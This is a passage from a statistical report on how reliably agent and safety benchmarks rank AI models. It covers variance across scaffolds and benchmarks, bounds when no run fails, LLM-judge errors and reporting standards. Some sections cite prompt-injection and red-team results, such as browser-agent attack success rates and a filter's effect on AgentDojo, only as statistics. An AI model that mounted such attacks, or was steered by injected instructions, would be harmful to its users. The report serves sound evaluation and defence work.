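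The post also reports that one model's score varied with the scaffold, by 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. It concludes that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice between the top two systems. That is useful to a buyer, but these differences can't show whether scaffolds change the order of models. According to the post, each scaffold in the data ran only one model, so the data can't distinguish a scaffold that helps every model equally from one that suits only the model it ran.

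High system reliability also applies only to the conditions included in the analysis. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes internal tests in which giving agents the most computing resources rather than the least changed their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by 6 points. Adding tasks would not remove that difference. On a leaderboard where developers run their own tests, the extra points would appear to come from the system.

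### Spending a fixed budget

If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, the benchmark becomes another facet, and a model's special aptitude for one benchmark counts as error. The formula for pooled data adds two terms, one for the model-by-benchmark interaction and one for the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and scaffold. Only adding benchmarks reduces the first term, while adding either benchmarks or scaffolds reduces the second. With the total number of tasks fixed, Hardy and colleagues project a G of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they are spread over nine.

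The published variance components also allow a comparison that includes scaffolds. Every design below uses 270 runs per model.

| Design | Projected G |
|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 270 tasks, 1 scaffold | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 135 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.55 |
| 9 benchmarks, 30 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 0.74 |
| 9 benchmarks, 15 tasks each, 2 scaffolds | 0.82 |

Halving the number of tasks to allow for a second scaffold makes the ranking more reliable in both cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.61 on the log-odds scale. At 0.05, the third design would have a G of 0.88, and the second scaffold would add about 0.02. At 0.61, G would be 0.57, and the second scaffold would add about 0.13. The table ignores the cost of setting up a benchmark or a scaffold and assumes that all benchmarks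 are about equally informative.

The benchmarks aren't equally informative in these data. When the team refitted the analysis without each benchmark in turn, removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the ratio of signal to error the most, to below 2, which corresponds to a G below 0.67. Nine benchmarks like Online-Mind2Web would produce a much less reliable ranking than the nine in the study.

The full set of runs costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced allocation would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. Using 14 tasks per benchmark would reduce the cost to $8,144, a saving of 83%, but with a G of about 0.71.

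To check this, the team drew 500 random subsets of tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the subset rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The same model came first in 83% of subsets, and models moved by about four places on average. Some of this agreement is automatic because each subset is part of the full set. The agreement also shows only that fewer tasks reproduce the full ranking, including any error from the choice of scaffolds.

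The Harbor Index, the second dataset, has 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, attempted by nine models in four scaffolds. Its results also favour breadth, but the analysis could use only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks each. Reliability fell when the team required four tasks per benchmark and fell again at five, possibly because the tasks were picked by hand rather than at random. The Harbor Index is therefore weak evidence for any particular number.

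Testers who study one system have a simpler choice, between adding new tasks and repeating the same ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each result as two draws, first a task from a population and then an attempt at that task. If a system fails 20% of the time and differences between tasks account for half of the variance, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points when each run uses a different task, and 2.2 points when 200 tasks are run five times each. New tasks are therefore better for estimating the average failure rate.

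New tasks cost money to write, however. If preparing a task costs as much as c runs, the standard result from survey sampling puts the best number of runs per task at

k = √(c × chance variance / variance between tasks)

In this example, k is 5 when a task costs as much as 25 runs.

### The check against outside benchmarks

Pooling the benchmarks also produces an estimate of each model's general ability, adjusted for the tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds it was tested with. Hardy and colleagues tested whether these estimates predict model rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than a plain average of scores does. Before each test, they removed any of the nine pooled benchmarks that overlapped with the outside one.

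They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders.

| Outside benchmark | Models | Tau, plain average | Tau, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The adjusted estimate does better every time, but the samples are small. Six models form 15 pairs, so the improvement on τ²-bench from 0.33 to 0.87 means that 14 pairs were in the right order instead of 10. The 95% intervals for all four improvements include zero. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, so a plain average can penalize a model for attempting the harder ones. Adjusting for benchmark difficulty might produce much of the gain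 even without adjusting for scaffolds.

### How much rests on sparse data

The counts in the first table limit what can be concluded from the model reliabilities. USACO has 14 model–scaffold pairs from 13 models, so exactly one model ran in both scaffolds. The difference between that model's two scores combines the scaffolds' general effect with the model's own interaction, and the two can't be separated because no other model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran in both scaffolds.

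When the data can't separate two variance components, the estimates depend more on the priors. The prior for each standard deviation has a median of about 1.9 on the log-odds scale, well above the pooled estimates of 0.79 for scaffolds and 0.36 for the model-by-scaffold interaction. A benchmark with two scaffolds provides only one difference between scaffolds, which does little to correct a prior that is too broad. On AssistantBench, a likelihood fit without priors estimated the scaffolds' share of variance at zero, while the Bayesian fit estimated it at 18%.

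The likelihood results that Hardy and colleagues publish make it possible to recalculate G without priors.

| Benchmark | G for models, Bayesian | G for models, likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GAIA | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| USACO | 0.38 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 0.18 | 0 |

The two methods agree on CORE-Bench Hard, τ-bench Airline and GAIA, where many models ran in more than one scaffold. They disagree on USACO and SWE-bench Verified Mini, where almost none did. The claim that models are harder to rank than systems is well supported on GAIA, but the 0.54 figure for SWE-bench Verified Mini deserves little weight.

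Most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. The order of models probably differs more between two such scaffolds than it would between two general-purpose ones, so a developer choosing between similar scaffolds may see a smaller interaction between model and scaffold.

Almost no combination of task, model and scaffold ran twice, so the residual mixes chance with effects that would recur if the same combination ran again. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did repeat their runs, testing 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. The configurations varied in instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and model. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

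The information given to the agent had a larger effect than any other deliberate change, including the choice of model. All three models were sizes of Qwen3.5, though, and a more varied set might have reversed that order. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. On a leaderboard, the single label "scaffold" would cover this interaction.

### A 3% share and a reliable ranking

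In the pooled data, general differences between models make up about 3% of the variance in single outcomes. This could mean that leaderboards mostly reflect specialization, with each model doing best on the tasks that suit it. That reading seems to conflict with a projected G of 0.75, but a small share is compatible with a high G when scores are averaged over many items. In the earlier worked example, the share was 1.6% and G was 0.79.

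The differences between models that remain after averaging reflect both general ability and specialization to particular benchmarks and scaffolds. On the log-odds scale, general ability has a variance of about 0.61, while the interactions of models with benchmarks, scaffolds and combinations of the two have a total variance of about 0.70. In a ranking from one benchmark and one scaffold, slightly more than half of these differences are therefore specific to those conditions. Over nine benchmarks, general ability accounts for about three quarters of these differences.

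For a single task, the variance from specialization (model-by-task) is about 0.77, which is larger than the general component. Someone who needs an agent for one job therefore learns more by testing a few models on that job than by reading a leaderboard.

### From ability to safety

The same algebra applies whatever the scores measure. If a scaffold changes some models' safety scores more than others', adding items can't remove that difference, so a ranking of model-scaffold systems can be reliable even when a ranking of models isn't. Spreading a fixed budget over more benchmarks also reduces the model-by-benchmark error in any average, if the benchmarks sample the class the reader cares about.

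These estimates come from ability benchmarks and can't be applied to safety benchmarks. The data don't show whether G for safety scores is closer to 0.15 or 0.84, or whether scaffolds change unsafe behaviour as much as they change success. When rates of unsafe behaviour are near zero, there are fewer failures to learn from. LLM judges also add a model-by-grader interaction, which most of these ability benchmarks avoid by checking answers with code.

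The advice to spread tasks over several benchmarks is the riskiest to transfer from ability benchmarks to safety benchmarks. Among the nine ability benchmarks, 32 of the 36 pairs rank the models in positively correlated orders, which suggests that they measure some shared ability that an average can estimate. Safety benchmarks can rank models in nearly opposite orders, as happened with the chat tests that reward refusing and the one that penalizes it. In the scaffold study by Gringras, the model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance in the average rates. An average over many such benchmarks may become more reliable and still be useless to a company worried only about prompt injection. That company should spread its budget over several tests of prompt injection.

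Measuring the variance components for safety would take a more regular design than the leaderboard's, but not a larger one. Running ten models in the same five scaffolds gives 36 degrees of freedom for the model-by-scaffold interaction, so its mean square has a typical error of about 24%. With 50 tasks and two runs of each, this design takes 5,000 runs per benchmark. Three benchmarks of the same behaviour would therefore need about half as many runs as Hardy and colleagues analysed.

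## When is a single number enough despite unknown variance?

Most people who choose a model can't first run ten models in five scaffolds, and according to Messing, no benchmark separates the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. They have to decide using two headline rates and perhaps the number of items.

### What a single number can do

Anyone deciding whether to release or buy a system eventually has to reduce the evidence to one yes-or-no judgement. If a benchmark publishes only separate scores, each reader has to decide how to weight them. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced MLCommons' chat benchmark, argues that nontechnical users need a single top-level grade for "Boolean decision-making". The benchmark gives this grade in addition to a separate one for each hazard.

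A single score loses little information when its parts measure the same behaviour. Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items are enough to recover a model's score on several individual chat benchmarks, although no single tendency describes all eight benchmarks.

A single score loses more information when it mixes frequent small harms with rare large ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. Their separate safety score is based on the violation rate times the average severity, so an agent that commits violations of severity 0.1 in 10% of tasks scores the same as one that commits violations of severity 1 in 1% of tasks. An operator who can undo small mistakes but not large ones shouldn't treat those two agents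 as equal.

A company that buys a finished agent, with its scaffold and filters, doesn't need the score to hold for other scaffolds, as long as it gets exactly the system the testers ran. MLCommons' rules require this match when developers advertise their results, and they count a tested system with a new system prompt as untested.

A single serious failure also shows that the behaviour is possible, even without a variance estimate. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test procedure falsely reports a failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a system that fails very rarely would usually pass too.

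A single recorded failure proves that a system can fail only if the failure is real. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, a batch of 100 harmless runs will contain at least one false failure about 39% of the time, so someone has to read the log to confirm it. Even a genuine failure doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or which of two systems is worse.

### The break-even calculation

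A reader who wants to know which system is worse can still ask how large the unknown interaction would have to be to cancel the difference in scores. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes two established methods, the Cornfield inequality and the E-value, for testing whether an unmeasured factor could explain an observed association, such as one between a habit and a disease.

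*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) applies the same idea to developers who may have tested many private variants of a model before publishing one. It calculates how many variants a developer could have tested, and how similar their scores would have to be, for a claimed lead to still hold. It doesn't estimate how many were actually tested.

The same approach works for scaffolds. The calculation below and the comparison that follows it are original arithmetic, not results from a published study. Suppose two models act unsafely on 35% and 20% of 400 items each, in one shared scaffold. The item-level standard error of the gap is

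√(0.35 × 0.65/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/400) = 3.1 points

The 15-point gap is 4.8 standard errors, which looks decisive. But each model's rate also contains that model's own deviation in this scaffold. If these deviations have a standard deviation of σ, they add 2σ² to the variance of the gap. The gap stops being significant at the 95% level when

15 = 1.96 × √(3.1² + 2σ²)

which gives σ = 4.9 points. If a change of scaffold typically moves a model by 4.9 points or more relative to other models, the data can't distinguish the 15-point gap from zero for someone who will use another scaffold.

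The break-even value depends little on how much the two models' failures overlap. It is 5.3 points if the failures are nested and 4.8 if the models share no failures and behave the same way on every run.

Adding items also makes little difference. Even with unlimited items, the 3.1 disappears but σ rises only to 5.4. The break-even calculation works for judges too, but there a tester can reduce the error without extra judging calls. If each item goes to a randomly chosen judge from a panel of ten, with the same assignments for both models, the average over items is also an average over ten judges.

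### Borrowing a value for the interaction

The break-even value is useful only if the reader has some idea of how large the interaction is. The scaffold study by Gringras gives a rough guide by listing how much the safety rate of each of six models changed between direct calls and each scaffold. For ReAct, the changes were +1.0, −0.8, +2.4, −2.8, −2.0 and −2.3 points. For map-reduce, they were −15.1, −6.9, +0.9, −6.1, −15.5 and +0.8 points.

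Each change is the difference between two deviations, one in the scaffold and one in direct calls. If both have the same variance, the spread of the changes is √2 times σ, so dividing it by √2 gives an estimate of σ.

| Scaffold | Standard deviation of the six changes | Estimate of σ | 95% interval for σ | 15-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 3.6 | 4.0 |
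| Multi-agent | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Map-reduce | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 to 12.6 | 1.9 |

The gap holds if the interaction is as large as ReAct's but not if it is as large as map-reduce's. The second result is close, because map-reduce's 5.1 is barely above the break-even value of 4.9, and six models are too few to estimate it more precisely.

Borrowing these values assumes that the new models, items and scaffolds resemble those in the study, and they may not. The changes are averages over four benchmarks (three for Gemini), so opposite movements can cancel and make σ too low for a single benchmark. On the sycophancy benchmark alone, the same calculation gives a σ of 9.1 points for map-reduce. Sampling noise, however, makes σ too high. It could account for up to about a third of the variance of the ReAct changes, so the true σ for ReAct may be nearer 1.2 points.

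Most of Gringras's items were also multiple-choice questions rather than agent tasks. In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, changing the scaffold typically shifted a model's score by about 12 points relative to the other models, or about 6 without the most extreme scaffold. The 15-point gap would be too small to rely on with either amount of variation.

Variance estimates may transfer more safely between models than between benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of their 54 models in turn, the largest variance components barely changed. The share due to tasks, for example, stayed between 32.0% and 33.4%. Removing an informative benchmark changed the estimates more. But the model-by-scaffold interaction is one of the smaller components, so this stability only indirectly supports borrowing an estimate of it.

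### Which gaps are large enough

A large gap between two scores can be meaningful even when the variance is unknown. In principle, a rate that averages 27% could vary across scaffolds with a standard deviation (σ) of nearly 45 points, but measured values are much smaller. Even with unlimited items, a gap has to exceed about 4 points to be significant if σ is 1.5, about 14 points if it is 5.1, and about 33 points if it is 12. A 40-point gap exceeds all three thresholds, while a gap of 3 points is too small at any of these values. Not knowing σ matters most for gaps between about 4 and 33 points.

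By this calculation, the 23-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol breaks even at a σ of about 7 points, assuming the largest possible item-level error. This σ is higher than the pooled map-reduce value but lower than the 12 points from the chemistry tests.

A large gap between two models' scores can still collapse. The 38-point sycophancy gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick did so under map-reduce, but that pair was the most extreme of ten, so it's a poor guide to what usually happens.

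Many published gaps are too small even without a change of scaffold. Anand collected 60 improvements from papers that used LLM judges, and the median was 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across the four item sets at their usual sizes. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's minimum. These minimums allow for a change of judge, so some improvements may be real for the judge the papers used.

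### When no run fails

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With 100 clean runs, the upper bound is 3%. (The 3.7% given earlier for 0 in 100 is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

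The bound rises quickly when the runs are related. The table shows the bound for four ways of producing 100 clean runs, calculated with the exact formula and adjusted for the design effect.

| Design | Equivalent independent runs | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated scenarios, one run each | 100 | 3.0% |
| 20 scenarios, five runs each, correlation 0.5 | 33 | 8.6% |
| 20 scenarios, five runs each, every rerun identical | 20 | 13.9% |
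| One scenario, 100 runs, every rerun identical | 1 | 95% |

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, warns that putting a reduced sample size into the binomial formula gives only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure probability, is more accurate. For the second design, it gives a bound of 6.4%, still more than twice the bound for unrelated scenarios.

Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary. They have to take an estimate from similar tests that did produce failures, or assume that runs of the same scenario are perfectly correlated and count scenarios instead of runs.

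When a test finds no harm, the lower bound on the probability of harm is also uninformative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method sets it to zero, so the test can't distinguish a rare harm from an impossible one.

Kaur argues that such tests are informative, but only about harms common enough for the sample size. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If they were independent, zero failures would put the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. To keep that chance below 5%, testers need 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

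Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, comparing possible harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. But one failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

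The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks the two rates equally likely. Under Kaur's rule, the regulator needs evidence that favours the lower rate by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

For rare harms that take several steps, testers can use fewer runs by starting some of them from intermediate states. If one run in ten reaches the first stage of an attack, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those completes it, the overall rate is 0.1%. With 300 complete runs, testers would see no completed attack about 74% of the time. With 100 runs from each of the three starting points, they could estimate the overall rate to within about half its value. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*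 (2026) builds on this method, known as multilevel splitting, to bound the risk of a whole sequence of actions. The method works only if the saved starting points resemble the states that agents reach on their own.

These bounds apply only to situations like those in the test, so a clean result does not limit the failure rate in deployment without a further assumption that links the test to actual use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on shares of passes and failures. They recommend calling these shares observed frequencies, not probabilities. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common risky requests are in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in risk.

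### Meeting a fixed limit

Some decisions depend on whether a score is within a limit, not on how it compares with another score. Suppose a company accepts an unsafe rate of up to 20%, and a system scores 15% on 400 items. The item-level standard error is 1.8 points, so the upper 95% bound is 17.9%, and the system appears to pass.

Absolute error matters here. If the judge's strictness, the scaffold's general effect and any interactions have a combined standard deviation of 2.5 points, the upper bound reaches 20%. A shift like the 7.3 points that map-reduce added in Gringras's study would cancel in a comparison of two models, but here it would raise the result from 15% to about 22%. A buyer of this exact system can ignore the scaffold's part of the error but not the judge's.

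MLCommons avoids much of this difficulty by grading most systems relative to a reference system, the worse of the two best-scoring small open-weight systems. A system with at most half the reference's rate of violations is "Very Good", and one with at least three times the rate is "Poor". The AILuminate paper names errors by the automatic evaluator as the largest source of uncertainty and says the error band around a score can span several grades. The evaluator's designers tried above all to avoid missing violations, so it flags many harmless answers. The paper argues that the reference system's score has the same bias, so grading relative to it substantially reduces the bias's effect on grades.

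That argument is only partly right, because the grade uses a ratio. If the evaluator misses a fifth of all violations, both rates fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. But false alarms do change it. Suppose the true rates are 1% for the system and 2% for the reference, and the evaluator flags 1% of harmless answers. The measured rates are then about 2% and 3%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which lowers the grade from "Very Good" to "Good", although the difference between the two rates is still about one percentage point.

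The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1%, or 12 violations in the 12,000 official prompts. With the same false-alarm rate of 1%, the evaluator would record about 120 violations for a perfectly safe system. No system has earned this grade, either in version 1.0 of the benchmark or in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The systems may not be safe enough, but too many false alarms would produce the same result. To show that the evaluator's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 independent harmless answers and find that it flagged none.

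## What should a benchmark report so that readers can judge a difference?

The break-even calculation requires a value for the interaction, which readers usually have to take from another study. Benchmark developers could remove much of this guesswork, partly by publishing results they already have.

### What papers disclose now

Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 on evaluation with LLM judges, found 628 and sampled 320. A language model successfully coded 312 of the sampled papers, and 227 of those used a judge to compare systems.

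| Disclosure | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty, such as an interval or a significance test | 45.8% |
| Gives the exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order in which the judge sees answers | 15.9% |

A person also coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The person found a statement about repetition in five papers and the model in six, so the row on repetition seems sound. If anything, its 19.8% is too high, because it includes papers that repeated a judgment only to swap the order of the answers. The row on judge versions is less certain, because the model found an exact version in 53% of the 30 papers and the person, who accepted looser descriptions, found one in 73%.

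Anand considers the judge and the number of items the minimum a paper must report for its claims to be checked, and only 146 of the 227 papers give both. Claims from papers that give both exceeded MT-Bench's minimum detectable difference in 40% of cases (14 of 35), compared with 24% (6 of 25) for claims from the other papers. Anand takes this as a sign that better-documented claims are more reliable, but the 16-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors.

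Most safety benchmarks mention uncertainty without measuring much of it. Yu and colleagues found that 198 of 210 benchmarks acknowledge it, typically in a disclaimer. Those that go further mostly check whether graders agree, and few repeat the runs or reword the prompts. One benchmark they examined closely, AIR 2024, tests whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies prohibit. Its developers checked their LLM judge against people but published refusal rates, such as 89%, without uncertainty intervals. In the catalogue by Li and colleagues, 26 of 45 entries lack even the number of tasks or tools.

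### What developers publish about their models

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's tests. No attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

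Readers can use the first result because it comes with the number of scenarios. If the 129 scenarios are independent, the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. They can use the second because it comes with the number of attempts, which reflects an attacker's ability to retry. If the attempts are independent, the success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from 0.13% to 2.0%. To judge the drop from 5.5% to 2.0%, readers also need the number of cases. With about 230 cases, the drop would be significant by the usual approximation, however much the two models' failures overlap.

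Anthropic also reports in the Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. These are two systems built on one model, so a single rate for "Opus 5" would hide that difference.

The card for GPT-6 Astra shows why a score needs a date and a version. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier test had been misconfigured. The same day, it noted that it had "updated some of the evaluations" of alignment and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. If a reader compares a later model's score on a new version with Astra's score on the old one, the difference could come from the test as well as the model. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on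 agents that run on Astra. A rate measured for Astra in one scaffold may not apply to these agents.

A rating can also change because the developer's knowledge has changed, even if the model's behavior has not. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who compared only the two ratings might conclude that the newer models had behaved worse in testing.

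Older cards differ in what they disclose. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included prompt-injection scores but no breakdown by type of agent and no rates over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates by type of agent. Relative improvements are the hardest of these to interpret, because "half as many successful attacks" could describe a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. Without the rate, a reader can't calculate even the binomial interval.

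### Reporting that needs no new runs

The easiest addition is a sentence that states the claim and the object of measurement. "Model A in scaffold 1 took unsafe actions more often than model B in scaffold 1" is a claim about two systems, while "Model A is less safe than model B" needs evidence from other scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues recommend estimating reliability for the particular claim instead of publishing one general coefficient, which readers could apply to the wrong claim.

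Prompt-injection results from Meta show why a benchmark should report what was tested and how many attempts each rate is based on. VentureBeat reports that two filters in Meta's LlamaFirewall together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. These figures describe the filters, so a buyer could not compare them directly with results for another developer's model. VentureBeat also reports that AgentDojo has 97 tasks, but 1.75% of 97 is 1.7 attacks, so the rate must have a different denominator, probably because testers combine each task with several injected instructions. A reader who used 97 to calculate a binomial confidence interval would get the wrong result.

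A results file should have one line per run, with the item number, the run number, the outcome and a label for the group the item came from. Readers can then calculate paired differences and clustered standard errors, instead of assuming that the two rates come from separate samples and that every item is independent. The benchmark's developers should still report the paired difference and its clustered interval, since most readers won't download the file.

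Developers worried about leaking the test can publish item-level results without the text of any item, since arbitrary item numbers are enough to match results across models. A developer unwilling to publish even that can report, for each pair of models, the number of items that both failed. From this count and each model's own number of failures, readers can calculate the standard error of the paired difference if each model was run once. Ten models need only 45 such counts. The counts don't account for groups of related items, so the developer would have to calculate the clustered standard error.

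A company that serves its model over the internet receives the benchmark's prompts whenever someone tests the model, so withholding the results protects the test items less than it might seem.

A benchmark should report the number of runs per item next to the rate and state that each run produced a new response. Otherwise a reader may take 1,000 results from 100 items for 1,000 independent tests, or take repeated stored replies as evidence that the model is perfectly consistent.

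A benchmark should report how many invalid outputs each model produced. Reporting each model's score twice, once with invalid outputs counted as safe and once as unsafe, shows whether that choice changes the ranking.

Yu and colleagues also list settings to record word for word, including the model's version and access date, the system prompt, the judge's version and the scoring instructions. Recording them takes almost no effort, and without that record nobody can tell whether a later difference comes from the model or from the test.

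### Who graded the runs, and who checked

A second grader requires more grading but no new agent runs. Its purpose is to reveal errors that affect some models more than others, so the benchmark should report disagreements separately for each model. An overall agreement rate can be high just because both graders rarely flag anything. If two graders each flag 2% of runs and never flag the same one, they still agree on 96%.

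When failures are rare, it matters which runs the second grader checks. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 2,000 runs. A random sample of 100 would include only about two of the flagged runs, so the second grader should check all 40 plus a sample of the others. If the second grader finds no missed failures among 100 unflagged runs, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures is about 3%, or up to 58 of the 1,960 unflagged runs. That is more than the 40 the judge flagged. Ruling out more than ten missed failures would take a sample of nearly 600 unflagged runs.

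The second judge should be a different model. Anand ran one judge through two providers and found that switching providers produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as switching models. Using a judge from another developer also guards against favouritism. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 graded all the AgentHarm runs, including its own. ODCV-Bench handles this better by taking the median of four judges' scores and dropping a judge when the tested model is from the same family.

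LLM judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Anand used more items and more judges to score news summaries that experts had also rated, the reliability of the system scores rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but their rank agreement with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. People therefore need to read some of the logs too, although human verdicts also vary. In the same data, experts disagreed about the order of systems more than the LLM judges did, and crowd workers disagreed even more.

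### What a second scaffold costs

A claim about models needs results from at least two scaffolds. The usual objection is that this requires too much testing. Running 200 items three times on each of three scaffolds, with two graders scoring every run, takes 1,800 agent runs and 3,600 gradings per model.

A partial design takes much less work. Testers run all 200 items once in the main scaffold. They then pick 50 of those items at random and run them twice more in the main scaffold and once in each of two others. A second grader scores every run of those 50 items, including the first. That makes 400 agent runs and 650 gradings per model.

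The table compares minimum detectable differences, in percentage points, calculated from the variance components in the earlier worked example. The calculation is original to this report. It weights the scaffolds equally, treats the residual as chance and leaves out grader errors.

| Design | Agent runs per model | Gradings per model | Minimum difference, interaction 1 | Minimum difference, interaction 36 |
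|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 scaffold, 1 run | 200 | 200 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Partial design | 400 | 650 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| 133 items, 3 scaffolds, 1 run | 399 | 399 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| Full crossing | 1,800 | 3,600 | 4.2 | 10.4 |

If the interaction is large, the partial design achieves most of the full crossing's improvement with less than a quarter of the runs. The full crossing still has only three scaffolds, so its minimum difference cannot fall below 9.6 points. If the interaction is small, the partial design is slightly worse than the simple test, because two of the three rates it averages come from only 50 items. In that case, an analyst could give the main scaffold more weight.

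Testers who only want to rank models should choose the third design, which beats the partial one in both columns for the same number of runs. However, it drops a third of the items, so its rates aren't comparable with earlier scores on all 200. It also can't separate chance from the three-way interaction, which is the main reason to repeat runs. When Anand looked for the most precise way to allocate a fixed number of judge calls, every solution used more items and judges and scored each answer once.

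The difference in cost depends on the tasks. At about $1.57 per run, the average in Hardy and colleagues' data, the simple test costs about $310 per model, the partial design $630 and the full crossing $2,800, before any extra grading. Building the scaffolds could easily cost more than running them, so it makes sense for benchmarks to share a few of them.

Testers who have results from several scaffolds can publish the minimum detectable difference, a decision study, and a table of variance components with intervals. Readers can then see from the components that a large general effect of scaffolds doesn't by itself threaten the ranking, and from the intervals that an estimate of zero doesn't prove an interaction is absent.

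Estimating the variance components reliably takes enough models. Testing two models in three scaffolds gives two degrees of freedom for the interaction between model and scaffold, so the interaction's mean square has a typical error of 100%. A developer comparing two versions of a product should publish the rate in each scaffold and leave estimating the variance components to someone who can pool several such tests. Pooling is possible only if the tests share some models and scaffolds.

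### What existing proposals leave out

Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard of eight items for agent-safety benchmarks:

- the threat model and the agent's authority
- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- the rate of needless refusals
- scores weighted by severity
- variance over several runs, with 95% intervals
- an audit of any LLM judge
- the correlation with general capability

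A benchmark could meet all eight and still use only one scaffold and report no item-level results. Its intervals would then cover only chance variation between runs, but readers could easily assume they also cover variation from new items or scaffolds.

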